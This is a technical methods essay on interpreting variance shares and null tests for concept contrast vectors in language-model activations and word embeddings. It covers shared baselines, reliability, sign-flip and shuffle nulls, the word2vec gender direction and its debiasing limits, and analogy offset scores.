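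The null value depends on the number of vectors as well as the number of dimensions. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used stories written by language models to compute contrast vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. They then measured how each vector shifted when the stories were presented in a different prompt format. The top ten principal components held 71–75% of the total squared length of these shifts, which the paper compares with 0.2–0.3% for shifts with no preferred direction. That baseline matches ten divided by the number of dimensions, which would be right for an unlimited number of shifts. For 1,036 random shifts, the formula above gives about 2%. The measured share is still far above this, but an error of that size could matter for a smaller effect.

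### Activations that crowd into few dimensions

Activations do not spread evenly over all directions, and this raises the null value. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA Consistency in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Context*, studied a fixed number of independent vectors with mean zero as the number of dimensions grows. Under mild conditions, their matrix of inner products approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so the variance share approaches $1/k$. The main condition is that the effective dimension grows without limit:

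$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This is the participation ratio again, but here the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes of the distribution the vectors come from. The condition holds if all the variances are equal or if the $i$-th variance is proportional to $1/i$. It fails if the variances fall faster than $1/i$ or if a few are much larger than the rest.

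Even when the condition holds, the null value can be far from its limit. For example, with variances proportional to $1/i$, a space of 4,096 dimensions has an effective dimension of about 48. Two random vectors then typically have a cosine of about 0.14 in magnitude, compared with 0.016 if the variances were equal. Replacing $d$ with 48 in the formula gives a rough null value of 21% for ten contrasts, about twice the floor.

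Variance is much more concentrated in some models. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared sentence vectors from 19 models. GPT-2, an early language model, had 41% of its variance in a single coordinate and an effective dimension of about two, out of 768. The vectors for two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. An average so close to 1 requires a large vector common to all the sentences, which cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. Subtraction does not remove the concentration of variance, because the difference between two independent activations has the same principal axes as the activations. Ten random contrasts spread evenly over two dimensions would have an average variance share of about 64%.

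It is safer to calculate a null value that accounts for the concentration of variance than to remove the leading directions before computing the share. A concept that causes a lot of variation might lie along one of those directions, so removing them could also remove the concept. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, Parupudi found that removing the top ten directions made cosines agree better with human judgements of similarity, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the top directions made the agreement slightly worse because those directions contained useful information.

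### Contrasts with a shared reference

Researchers often subtract one baseline, such as a neutral prompt, from several concepts. Suppose the concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and the baseline $r$ all have length one and are all at right angles, so that the concepts have nothing in common. The inner product of two contrasts is

$$(c_i - r)^\top (c_j - r) = r^\top r = 1$$

because the other three terms are zero. Each contrast has a squared length of 2, so every pair has a cosine of 0.5. The equal-cosine formula then gives an uncentred share of

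$$\frac{1+(k-1)/2}{k} = \frac{k+1}{2k}$$

The expected share is 75% for two contrasts and 55% for ten, and it never falls below 50% however many contrasts there are. For ten contrasts, the common direction has a cosine of 0.95 with $-r$, so it mostly points away from the baseline and would be much the same if ten other unrelated concepts replaced the first ten.

The effect grows with the length of the baseline vector. If its squared length is $\rho$ times that of each concept vector, the cosines are $\rho/(1+\rho)$. A baseline twice as long as the concept vectors gives cosines of 0.8 and a variance share of 82% for ten contrasts.

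A shared reference can produce a common direction even when none of the concepts affects the model. Suppose a researcher estimates ten concept averages and one baseline average from the same number of prompts each, and all the prompts come from a single distribution. The true contrasts are then zero, so the estimated contrasts are only noise. The error in the baseline average enters all ten with the same sign, so the expected cosine between any two is again about 0.5. Using ten times as many prompts for the baseline reduces it to about 0.09, and using a separate sample of baseline prompts for each contrast reduces it to zero.

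Separate samples remove only the part of the effect that comes from noise. If every baseline prompt is about the weather, each contrast will still include a direction away from weather. To remove that direction, each contrast needs a different baseline concept. Scherbakov and colleagues use a named opposite of each concept as its baseline, and they write both stories in a pair from the same setup.

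Centring removes the shared reference exactly, because $r$ is the same in every contrast and in their average. It would also remove a concept that all the contrasts share. Without centring, the variance share can't distinguish ten concepts that resemble each other from ten that merely differ from the same baseline.

Subtracting the average of the other concepts from $c_i$ gives $k/(k-1)$ times the difference between $c_i$ and the average of all $k$ concepts, which amounts to centring the concept vectors. If the vectors are orthogonal and equally long before centring, the share is $1/(k-1)$, or 11% for ten concepts, without the inflation that a separate baseline causes. But Scherbakov and colleagues point out that each contrast's meaning then depends on which other concepts are in the set. For example, if most of the others are negative emotions, a vector for calm may largely represent the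 difference between positive and negative feeling.

### All differences among the same concepts

Another common construction takes every pairwise difference among $m$ concepts. Ten concepts give 45 differences, but these span at most nine dimensions, because each is a combination of the nine differences between one fixed concept and the others. The floor on the variance share is therefore $1/(m-1)$, or 11% for ten concepts, rather than 1/45, or about 2%.

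In fact, without scaling, the differences contain the same information as the centred concept vectors. Let $a_i = c_i - \bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of the concepts. Subtracting the average from both concepts leaves their difference unchanged, so

$$\sum_{i<j} (c_i - c_j)(c_i - c_j)^\top = \sum_{i<j} (a_i - a_j)(a_i - a_j)^\top = m \sum_{i} a_i a_i^\top$$

The last step holds because the $a_i$ add up to zero, which cancels the cross terms. The left side determines the singular value decomposition of the uncentred differences, and the right side determines an ordinary PCA of the concepts. The two differ only by the factor $m$, so they have the same components and the same variance shares. Computing all the differences therefore adds no evidence beyond the PCA.

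The differences between three concepts form the sides of a triangle. Because the sides lie in a plane, the top direction's share of the variance can't be below 50%, and it is exactly 50% when the concepts are equidistant. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 gives 78%, or 67% if each side is first scaled to unit length, even though two of its sides are at right angles. Someone who mistook the sides for three separate contrasts would compare both figures with a floor of 33% instead of 50%.

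### Noise and reliability

Noise that is independent between contrasts usually lowers their cosines. Suppose an estimated contrast is the true contrast plus independent noise that is nearly orthogonal to it. The reliability $r$ is the fraction of the estimate's squared length that comes from the true contrast. (This $r$ is a number, not the baseline vector above.) Two independent estimates of the same contrast then have an expected cosine of about $r$, and estimates of two different contrasts have a cosine of about

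$$\cos(\text{estimates}) \approx \sqrt{r_1 r_2}\,\cos(\text{true contrasts})$$

The factor $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$ is therefore a ceiling, because parallel contrasts can't be expected to have a higher cosine than this. Researchers can measure reliability by splitting the prompts for one contrast in half, computing a vector from each half and taking the cosine. This gives the reliability of a vector based on half the data. For the full set, psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula, which for a sample $q$ times as large gives

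$$r_q = \frac{qr}{1+(q-1)r}$$

Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors from two independent samples of 8 stories per side had a median cosine of 0.39–0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per side, it was 0.91–0.93. The formula predicts exactly this 128-story range from the 8-story cosines. It also predicts the median cosine between halves of their full set (0.994–0.995) from the cosine between quarters (0.988–0.990). The full-set comparisons kept each story with its matched opposite, which reduces noise, whereas the smaller samples drew the two sides independently.

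Noise of this size has a large effect on the share. Ten perfectly parallel contrasts would have an expected share of only 49% at a reliability of 0.43, and 93% at a reliability of 0.92. A share of 49% could therefore come from perfect agreement measured with 8 stories per side, or from moderate agreement measured with hundreds. Dividing the cosines by their ceilings corrects for this on average, but it also magnifies random errors and can produce cosines above 1.

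Reliability varies between concepts even when the sample sizes are the same. In the data of Scherbakov and colleagues, vectors took more stories to stabilize when the two sides of a contrast used similar words. Truthfulness against lying was among the slowest 5% of concepts to stabilize in all three models tested. A contrast like this could point in a different direction from the others in a set only because its vector is noisier.

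The split must also cover every source of sampling error. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study classifiers that separate a fixed set of concept examples from random examples. They show that the variance of the resulting vector falls roughly as one over the number of random examples, and prove a similar result for the difference of means. But every run uses the same concept examples, so vectors from different runs share any error from those examples and could agree almost perfectly while all being wrong. Splitting both sides of the contrast would reveal this error.

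Even a full split-half test measures only how well the result would repeat with more prompts from the same source. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, had two language models write texts for the same six concepts from identical instructions. They ran all the texts through one reward model, which scores how much people would like a response, and computed contrast vectors from its activations. Vectors from halves of one writer's texts had cosines of 0.85–0.99. Between writers, the average was only 0.667:

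| Concept | Cosine between writers |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |

The vectors for repetition pointed in somewhat opposite directions, although Eldagla and colleagues inspected both sets of texts and judged them correct. Without repetition, the average is 0.85, close to the 0.865–0.873 that Scherbakov and colleagues found between their two writers. Sampling noise explains very little of the difference between those two writers, since halves of Scherbakov and colleagues' mixed data agreed at over 0.99. For a claim meant to hold regardless of who wrote the prompts, agreement between writers is a more relevant ceiling than split-half agreement.

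A vector can classify texts well even if its direction depends on whose writing it was computed from. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from one writer's stories, and these vectors separated the other writer's stories almost perfectly. Low agreement between writers' vectors therefore weakens the claim that a concept has a single direction much more than the claim that the concept can be decoded.

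### What different null tests preserve

A formula for the null value can't include every feature of the data, so a better approach is to generate artificial contrasts without the common concept and compute their share. The answer depends on which features of the real contrasts the artificial ones keep. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compare three methods in a steering experiment. Their real vector was a difference of means meant to make Qwen3-14B, an open language model, less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They generated 320 artificial vectors with each method:

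| Artificial vector | What it keeps | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Number of dimensions | 0.014 |
| Random direction within the top eight principal components of the activations | Subspace with the most variance | 0.338 |
| Average of the real pair contrasts after randomly reversing some | Prompts, pairing and method of averaging | 0.577 |

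Random directions are a weak baseline because they ignore how activations concentrate in a few dimensions. In the second row, the cosines between the real vector and random directions in eight dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.338. It would be 0.354 if the real vector lay entirely within those dimensions. The squared ratio of these values implies that about 91% of the real vector's squared length lies in eight of the model's 5,120 dimensions, compared with 0.16% for a typical random vector. This result could be partly circular if the prompts used to find the eight dimensions included those used to compute the vector.

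Concept vectors from one source can also overlap for reasons that a random-direction test doesn't control for. Eldagla and colleagues built a library of eleven concepts with an entropy-based effective rank of only 3.48, compared with almost 11 for random vectors. Some of the overlap is probably real, since five of the concepts describe the quality of a response. But almost any selection from this library would exceed a null value based on random directions, so we learn little about the particular concepts selected when they exceed it.

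To use the second method for a variance share, a researcher would draw $k$ random vectors in the main subspace and compute their share. The result depends heavily on the size of the subspace. Ten random vectors in eight dimensions have an average share of about a third. To avoid choosing a cutoff, the researcher could keep all the dimensions and give each the variance it has among differences between unrelated prompts.

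The third method changes which member of each prompt pair is subtracted from the other, before averaging. Write $d_1, \dots, d_n$ for the contrasts from the $n$ individual pairs. An artificial vector is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This keeps the prompts and anything unusual about the model's activations, but breaks the connection between the concept and the order of subtraction.

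It doesn't necessarily give an unrelated direction. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is approximately

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i^\top u)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}}$$

where $u$ is the direction of the real average. For the vector in the table, $A$ is 0.606, reasonably close to the measured 0.577. $A^2$ is the fraction of the pair contrasts' squared length that lies along $u$, so their unscaled, uncentred variance share is at least $A^2$, or 37% here. Over three sets of prompts and seven layers each, $A$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.98. When the pair contrasts agree closely, randomly reversing them mostly leaves vectors along the same line.

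This affected the steering result. The real vector had a larger average effect than any of the 320 vectors from each of the first two methods. But four of the 320 vectors with random reversals had larger effects, and the test missed its significance threshold. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector. Luo and colleagues stress that this overlap limits what the test can distinguish but doesn't make it invalid.

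The problem is worse for a variance share computed from averages scaled to unit length. If every pair contrast for every concept lay on one line, each artificial average would lie on that line too. Real and artificial averages would both have a share of 100%, so the test could never detect the common direction. Averaging $n$ consistent contrasts preserves their length, but randomly reversing them first shrinks the average by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. A researcher could therefore also compare the largest singular value of the unscaled averages, which depends on their lengths.

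Reversing whole contrasts after averaging can't test an uncentred share. As with the honesty contrasts, the share doesn't depend on signs, so every artificial share equals the real one. The reversals do change the mean pairwise cosine, so they can test for a common orientation. The number of distinct sign patterns limits this test. Three contrasts have only four patterns, because reversing all three changes none of the cosines, so the $p$-value can't be below 25%. Ten contrasts have 512 patterns.

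Shuffling labels also fails as a null test for a variance share if the contrasts have already been computed, because renaming them doesn't change the share. The shuffle has to come before the subtraction, for instance by randomly dividing all the prompts for a contrast into two groups or, for word relations, by giving each word a partner from another pair. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, could shuffle finished averages because their statistic compares positions with a stated order. They told models that the days of the week came in a new order and tested whether the average activations for the days rearranged to match. Before centring, the average cosine was 0.986 between neighbouring days in the new order and 0.979 between neighbouring days in the usual order, so high cosines were almost no evidence of rearrangement. For a null test, they randomly reassigned the day names to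 the averages, which keeps all the lengths and angles and changes only which day has which position.

Reversals and shuffles both assume that the labels would be interchangeable without the concept. If the prompts with the concept are always longer, for example, shuffling also removes the effect of length, so length alone could push the observed share above the null value. These tests can show that the labelled groups differ consistently, but not that the concept causes the difference.

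Gröger and colleagues turn artificial shares into a $p$-value by counting how many of $K$ artificial scores are at least as high as the real one, adding one, and dividing by $K+1$. With 99 artificial sets, the lowest possible $p$-value is 1%. If a researcher reports only the layer with the highest share, that share should be compared with each artificial set's own highest share over the same layers. Otherwise a deeper model could appear to have a stronger common direction just because it has more layers.

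### What a report should state

Readers need enough information to work out the floor, judge the null value and see how far noise could have lowered the result:

- The number of contrasts, $k$, and the number of concepts if the contrasts are differences among the same set.
- The construction of each contrast, including the number and source of the prompts, how they are paired, and whether contrasts share a baseline concept or baseline prompts.
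- Whether the contrasts are scaled to unit length, whether their average is subtracted, and which inner product is used if it is not the ordinary one.
- The layer and token position, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the shares.
- The null value, with the range of artificial shares and the method that produced them.
- The reliability of the contrasts, from split halves and, for broader claims, from prompts by different writers.

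An invented report might read: "We computed ten contrasts, each from 128 matched pairs with its own baseline, scaled them to unit length and did not centre them. At layer 20, which we chose in advance, the variance share was 52%. When we shuffled labels within each contrast, the share averaged 18% and was below 23% in 95% of shuffles. Reliability was 0.95, so perfectly parallel contrasts would have given about 96%."

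## Gender and other word relations in word embeddings

One of the first variance shares of this kind came from research on gender stereotypes in word embeddings, which store a single vector for each word regardless of context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied a word2vec embedding that represents each of three million English words and phrases with 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. Vector arithmetic solves the king and queen analogy, but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". To remove such associations, they looked for a gender direction and found one that accounts for most of the variation among ten pairs of words. Later work found that removing this direction leaves many stereotypes in place, and that for other relations, differences between words can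 be parallel even when the words are paired at random.

### Ten pairs of words

The difference between the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" would equal the difference between those for "gal" and "guy" if each pair differed only in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why such differences aren't parallel: each pair has its own associations, some words have second meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation or "man" a station), and word counts from a finite set of texts are noisy. They therefore combined ten pairs, scaled each difference to unit length and ran a principal component analysis. For comparison, they repeated the analysis on ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

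Their bar chart shows one dominant component for the gender pairs and a gradual decline for the random vectors. Responsibly's *Demo*, which documents a software library for auditing bias, gives figures from a reimplementation. In the same word2vec embedding, the first three components explain 60.5%, 12.7% and 9.9% of the variance. In fastText, another embedding, the first two explain 53.1% and 18.4%. With ten contrasts, the first component's share can't be lower than 10%, and the approximation for random vectors puts it at about 14%.

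Responsibly doesn't scale the differences to unit length, but it prints how far each word lies along the common direction and a factor for working out the length of each difference. The cosines below are calculated from those figures. The last column comes from a test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress". They took the 50 most common female and 50 most common male suggestions, and classified each by which member of the pair it was closer to.

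| Pair | Cosine with the common direction | Gendered words classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| herself − himself | 0.95 | 93% |
| she − he | 0.95 | 92% |
| her − his | 0.91 | 84% |
| woman − man | 0.82 | 90% |
| daughter − son | 0.75 | 93% |
| girl − boy | 0.74 | 90% |
| gal − guy | 0.71 | 85% |
| mother − father | 0.69 | 91% |
| Mary − John | 0.57 | 75% |
| female − male | 0.35 | 84% |

These cosines give an unscaled share of 61%, in line with the reported figure, and a share of at least 58% after scaling. The common direction is closest to the pronoun pairs and furthest from "female − male", the pair that names the concept. But "female − male" classifies gendered words as accurately as "her − his". Because all the word vectors have length one, choosing whichever word in the pair is closer is the same as using the pair's difference as a linear probe with a threshold of zero. Two probes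 with quite different directions can therefore be equally accurate.

The researchers chose only ten pairs, by hand, and may have happened to pick pairs that agree unusually well. Three of the ten are forms of the same pronoun, but this repetition can't explain the result on its own, since three identical contrasts and seven orthogonal ones would have a share of only 30%. Based on the table, the other seven pairs alone must have a share of at least 45%, compared with about 19% for seven random vectors.

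Selection is harder to rule out, but a larger set provides some evidence. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) report in a preprint, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, that the first component explains about 48% of the variance. They don't give the number of pairs, but it must be more than ten, because their first ten components leave a few percent of the variance unexplained. For a set that large, 48% is still far above what random vectors would give. However, it isn't clear whether they centred the differences. They assume the differences have a mean of zero, which is not generally true when every difference is male minus female.

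### What the code computes

Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they computed the principal components of the ten differences. Their published code instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its words and runs PCA on the resulting twenty vectors. The two methods give the same components if the differences are not centred, though a comment in the source code of Responsibly calls the written description a mistake because it doesn't match the code.

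Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, write the matrix that the method decomposes as

$$C = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|D_n|} \sum_{i \in D_n} (w_i - \mu_n)(w_i - \mu_n)^\top$$

where $D_n$ is a set of words that differ mainly in gender, $|D_n|$ is the number of words in it, $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $\mu_n$ is the average vector for the set. In a pair with difference $d_n$, one word minus the midpoint is $\tfrac{1}{2}d_n$ and the other is $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_n$. The sign disappears when each vector is multiplied by itself, so

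$$C = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n d_n^\top$$

This is the matrix for an uncentred decomposition of the differences, multiplied by ¼, so the components and their shares are the same. PCA software will subtract the average of the twenty vectors, but that average is zero. Responsibly's output is consistent with this, because it lists ten components with nonzero variance, and ten centred differences would have at most nine.

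The distinction matters to anyone who follows the paper's wording using standard software, because that software centres its input. Based on the figures behind the table, centring the ten differences would remove about nine-tenths of their squared length along the common direction. The leading component would then describe something else, such as how pronouns differ from names.

Responsibly also returns no direction if the first component explains less than 50% of the variance. FastText passes narrowly, and Kresin and colleagues' larger set would fail. The threshold does not depend on the number of pairs, so two contrasts would always pass, while fifty contrasts with a 45% share would fail even though that share is strong evidence against independent random directions.

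### What remains after removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the gender direction $g$ to edit the embedding. For each word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they ablated $g$ by subtracting the word vector's component along it, then rescaled the remainder to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words were equally far from every neutral word.

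They measured what they call direct bias by averaging the absolute cosine between $g$ and each of 327 occupation words. The result was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random vectors in 300 dimensions. The edit makes the direct bias of neutral words zero by construction. In Responsibly's run, it lowered accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74.0% to 73.7% and hardly changed agreement with human similarity judgements. This suggests that those benchmarks depend little on the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction contains all the gender information.

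The original paper has an example of what the direction misses. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "football" to "softball", two words that ought to be neutral. "Bookkeeper" and "receptionist" were among the five closest to "softball". To estimate how much of this was due to gender, they calculated how much the similarity between two words falls when $g$ is removed. The similarity to "softball" falls by 67% for "receptionist" but only about 20% for "bookkeeper". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer in the top five, but "bookkeeper" was still there.

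*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that debiasing methods in general cover up gender bias without removing it. Vargas and Cotterell reran two of the paper's tests. In the first, they took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which gender each word was biased towards, and tested it on the rest. After removal, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% on the word2vec vectors and from 97.8% to 75.7% on GloVe, a third embedding. Guessing would give about 50% on either.

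In their second test, they counted how many of the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession's name were male-biased words, and correlated this count with the profession's original bias. The correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 in word2vec and from 0.76 to 0.68 in GloVe. The professions no longer had a component along $g$, but most of their neighbours were still words of the same gender.

This is unsurprising because "nurse" and "receptionist" appear in different texts from "captain" and "warrior", and those texts differ in many ways that correlate with gender. Each difference has its own direction, and subtracting the component along $g$ leaves the parts orthogonal to $g$ unchanged. The ten pairs can't reveal these other directions either, because "she" and "he" don't differ in whether they concern hospitals or ships. Some of what the classifier picks up is therefore subject matter. Whether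 to call that gender bias depends on the application, but in a program that ranks job applicants, it could have much the same effect as gender bias.

Another possible explanation is that the gender information lies on a curve rather than a straight line. Vargas and Cotterell tested this with kernel PCA, which replaces the inner product between two word vectors with a non-linear function of them. This is equivalent to mapping the words into a larger space and finding the leading directions there. They tried several functions, including polynomials up to the fourth degree, and none was clearly better than the linear method. On word2vec, the classifier's accuracy after removal was 71.5–72.0% with three of the non-linear versions, slightly worse than the linear method's 70.2%. On GloVe, one version left the accuracy at 91.4%.

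They conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias and is a suitable assumption, though they note that other non-linear methods might give different results. I think the evidence supports only the narrower claim that these curved alternatives extract no more from the pairs than a straight line does. It doesn't show that the line captures most of the bias in words outside the pairs, since the linear method also leaves the classifier well above chance.

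Vargas and Cotterell also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one set of words is closer than another to male words, relative to female ones. It gives an effect size, where zero means no association and positive values mean the stereotypical one:

| Sets compared | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 1.16 |
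| Maths and arts | 1.00 | −0.54 | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| Science and arts | 1.16 | 0.29 | 1.28 | −1.07 |

The association of men with careers and women with family survives in both embeddings. That test represents gender by first names, while the other two use words such as "male" and "female". Only one of the ten original pairs consists of names, and its cosine with the common direction is 0.57, so the direction may miss much of what distinguishes male names from female ones. The value of −1.07 is a large association opposite to the stereotype, but it doesn't count as significant because the test is only for associations that match the stereotype.

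Kresin and colleagues tested whether removing more components would reduce bias further. In word2vec, GloVe and fastText, direct bias fell almost to zero when they removed the first component, and removing any other component on its own had a negligible effect. WEAT scores changed more slowly and sometimes rose as they removed further components. Removing more components also moved the word vectors further from their original positions, and fewer words kept the same nearest neighbours.

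Some of these findings follow from the algebra. Removing a component leaves a word with no projection onto it, so direct bias must disappear if the gender direction is the first component, and nearly disappear if the two are close. (The result also suggests that Kresin and colleagues didn't centre the differences in a way that removed gender from the first component.) Similarly, removing each extra component can only move a word further from where it started. The WEAT result is more informative because the algebra doesn't require those associations to survive. It suggests that they don't lie mainly along the leading directions of the gender pairs, even though the first of these accounts for about half the variance.

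### Parallel differences without a relation

Other relations besides gender also seemed to have a direction. The analogy tests for word2vec covered grammatical relations, such as plurals, and factual ones, such as the capitals of countries. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) examined whether success on these tests shows that a relation has a consistent direction.

They write a test item as two pairs, $(a, a^*)$ and $(b, b^*)$, for example France and Paris, then China and Beijing. The difference $o_a = a^* - a$ is called an offset, and $o_b$ is the offset for the second pair. The test adds $o_a$ to $b$ and checks whether $b^*$ is the nearest word. Ignoring lengths, the score for the correct answer is

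$$(b + o_a) \cdot b^* = b \cdot b^* + o_a \cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b$$

Only the middle term measures whether the offsets agree. The first term is the similarity between China and Beijing, and in word2vec it is by far the largest. Test designers also usually forbid the three input words as answers, which hides how little the offset contributes. For grammatical inflections such as plurals, Fournier and colleagues found 68.6% accuracy under this rule, but only 9.9% when the input words were allowed. The usual wrong answer is then $b$ itself, so adding the offset often doesn't move the result far enough from $b$.

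The analogy test is therefore a poor measure of whether offsets are parallel. To measure this directly, Fournier and colleagues define the offset concentration score (OCS), the average cosine over all pairs of offsets for a relation. The OCS is the same as the mean pairwise cosine, so it determines the smallest possible variance share in the same way.

A high score still doesn't show that the embedding represents the relation. Countries tend to appear in similar sentences, so their vectors form a cluster, and capitals form another. Write each country as $K + x_i$ and its capital as $L + y_i$, where $K$ and $L$ are the centres of the clusters and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are what is specific to each place. The offset is then

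$$(L - K) + (y_i - x_i)$$

Suppose $L - K$ has length 2, every $x_i$ and $y_i$ has length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. Any two offsets then have an inner product of 4 and squared lengths of 6, so their cosine is 0.67. But the embedding has no information about which capital belongs to which country, so the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris would also have a cosine of 0.67. The variance share would stay above two-thirds however many pairs we added.

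If the embedding represents the relation, the part specific to Paris should resemble the part specific to France. In the ideal case $y_i = x_i$, so every correct offset is exactly $L - K$ and the cosines are all 1. Mismatched offsets would still have cosines of 0.67, or less if they involve the same places. Shuffling the pairs therefore lowers the cosines only if the embedding represents the relation.

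The pairing consistency score (PCS) measures whether the offsets between correctly paired words are more parallel than those between mismatched words. Fournier and colleagues keep the first word in each pair and randomly reassign the second words, avoiding correct matches. They compute all the cosines between the true offsets and all the cosines between the shuffled ones, then calculate how well a threshold separates the two sets. This is equivalent to the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. The score is the average over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means complete separation, and 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones.

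They applied both scores to a benchmark of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. It groups the relations into inflections (such as plurals), derivations (which form new words with prefixes or suffixes), encyclopedic facts (such as capitals and animal sounds) and lexicographic relations (such as synonyms and antonyms). The results for word2vec, averaged within each type, were:

| Type of relation | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | OCS, mismatched types of word | PCS |
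|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.175 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.539 |

The fourth column pairs words from unrelated lists, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. In three of the four rows, these meaningless pairs have more parallel offsets than the real ones, probably because unrelated lists are further apart. When Fournier and colleagues drew both words at random from the vocabulary, the score was zero. When they kept the second words of the encyclopedic pairs and drew only the first at random, the score was 0.204, slightly higher than for the true pairs. Clustering only the second words is enough to raise the score, much as a shared reference is, because the offsets all end in roughly the same place.

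The choice of null value therefore makes a large difference. By the formula for the mean pairwise cosine, an average offset concentration of 0.198 over 50 pairs means an average variance share of at least 21%. This is much stronger evidence for a common direction when compared with 50 random vectors in 300 dimensions, which would have a share of about 4%, than when compared with the shuffled pairs, which would have at least 19%. Most of the apparent agreement among encyclopedic offsets comes from the clusters. Shuffling has the largest effect on inflections, where it removes about 62% of the average cosine.

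The two scores also rank the relations differently. Encyclopedic offsets are more parallel than derivational ones but depend less on correct pairing. Word2vec scored much higher than Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge, in the standard analogy test for inflections (68.6% against 36.0%), but Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency (0.924 against 0.851). Average pairing consistency for lexicographic relations was at most 0.552 in all six embeddings tested.

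The pairing consistency score measures how reliably the true cosines exceed the shuffled ones, but not by how much, so a high score doesn't mean that the offsets are close to parallel. Both scores also keep the signs of the cosines, and antonyms have no natural order, so a low score for antonyms is only weak evidence against a common line.

Whether a low PCS is a problem depends on the claim. A direction from the cluster of countries to the cluster of capitals can still be used to distinguish the two kinds of word, so it supports the claim that this distinction can be decoded. But it can't take us from France to Paris in particular. For gender, researchers usually want the difference between the two classes. "Mother" minus "son" is still a female word minus a male one, and averaging over such mismatched pairs could give a gender direction. Matching "mother" with "father" mainly helps by cancelling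 differences in age and generation.

The ten gender pairs agree unusually well by this measure. The cosines calculated from Responsibly's figures imply a mean pairwise cosine of at least 0.5, compared with 0.295 for inflections, the most consistent of the four types in word2vec. This is probably both because gender is unusually regular in English and because the researchers chose good examples. The result for gender is a poor guide to other relations.

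### Relations in language model activations

In a language model, a word's activation encodes its meaning along with much other information, such as its spelling and grammatical role. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether this other information obscures relations between words in the open model Llama-2-7b. They got each word's activation by putting the word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to". They then computed Athens minus Greece plus China, for example, and checked whether the nearest word was Beijing.

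Earlier work had identified attention heads that copy the meanings of words from earlier in a text, and others that copy the exact tokens. Each head's weights include a matrix that determines what the head takes from an activation and adds to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues summed these matrices for the 80 heads that most strongly copy meanings, then multiplied every activation by the sum before doing the arithmetic. They call this a concept lens. A token lens does the same with the heads that copy exact tokens. The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% with raw activations to 80%.

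The gain depended on the relation. The concept lens worked best for capitals and family words, and the token lens worked best for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding". Either lens worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for plural verbs, perhaps because a verb's plural form has more to do with agreement than meaning. For most tasks, the better lens also beat a control that used all the model's attention heads, so the improvement doesn't come only from passing activations through attention weights.

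Clusters alone can't explain a correct answer here, because the nearest word has to be Beijing, not just any capital. The test also seems to have allowed input words as answers, since Feucht and colleagues report that many errors were input words. But it searched only the words in each task, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary.

A lens amounts to a choice of inner product, so it could also raise the variance share of a set of contrasts. Feucht and colleagues took their lens from heads that other research had identified by their copying behaviour, so such an increase would mean more than if they had chosen the lens to produce it. They also found that the lens stays accurate with only about 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, which fits the idea that these relations occupy a small part of the activation space.

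Opposites failed under every version because, as Feucht and colleagues explain, no single offset can turn every word into its opposite. That would require "possible" minus "impossible" to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Relations that map many words to one answer, such as a word to its first letter, also mostly failed.

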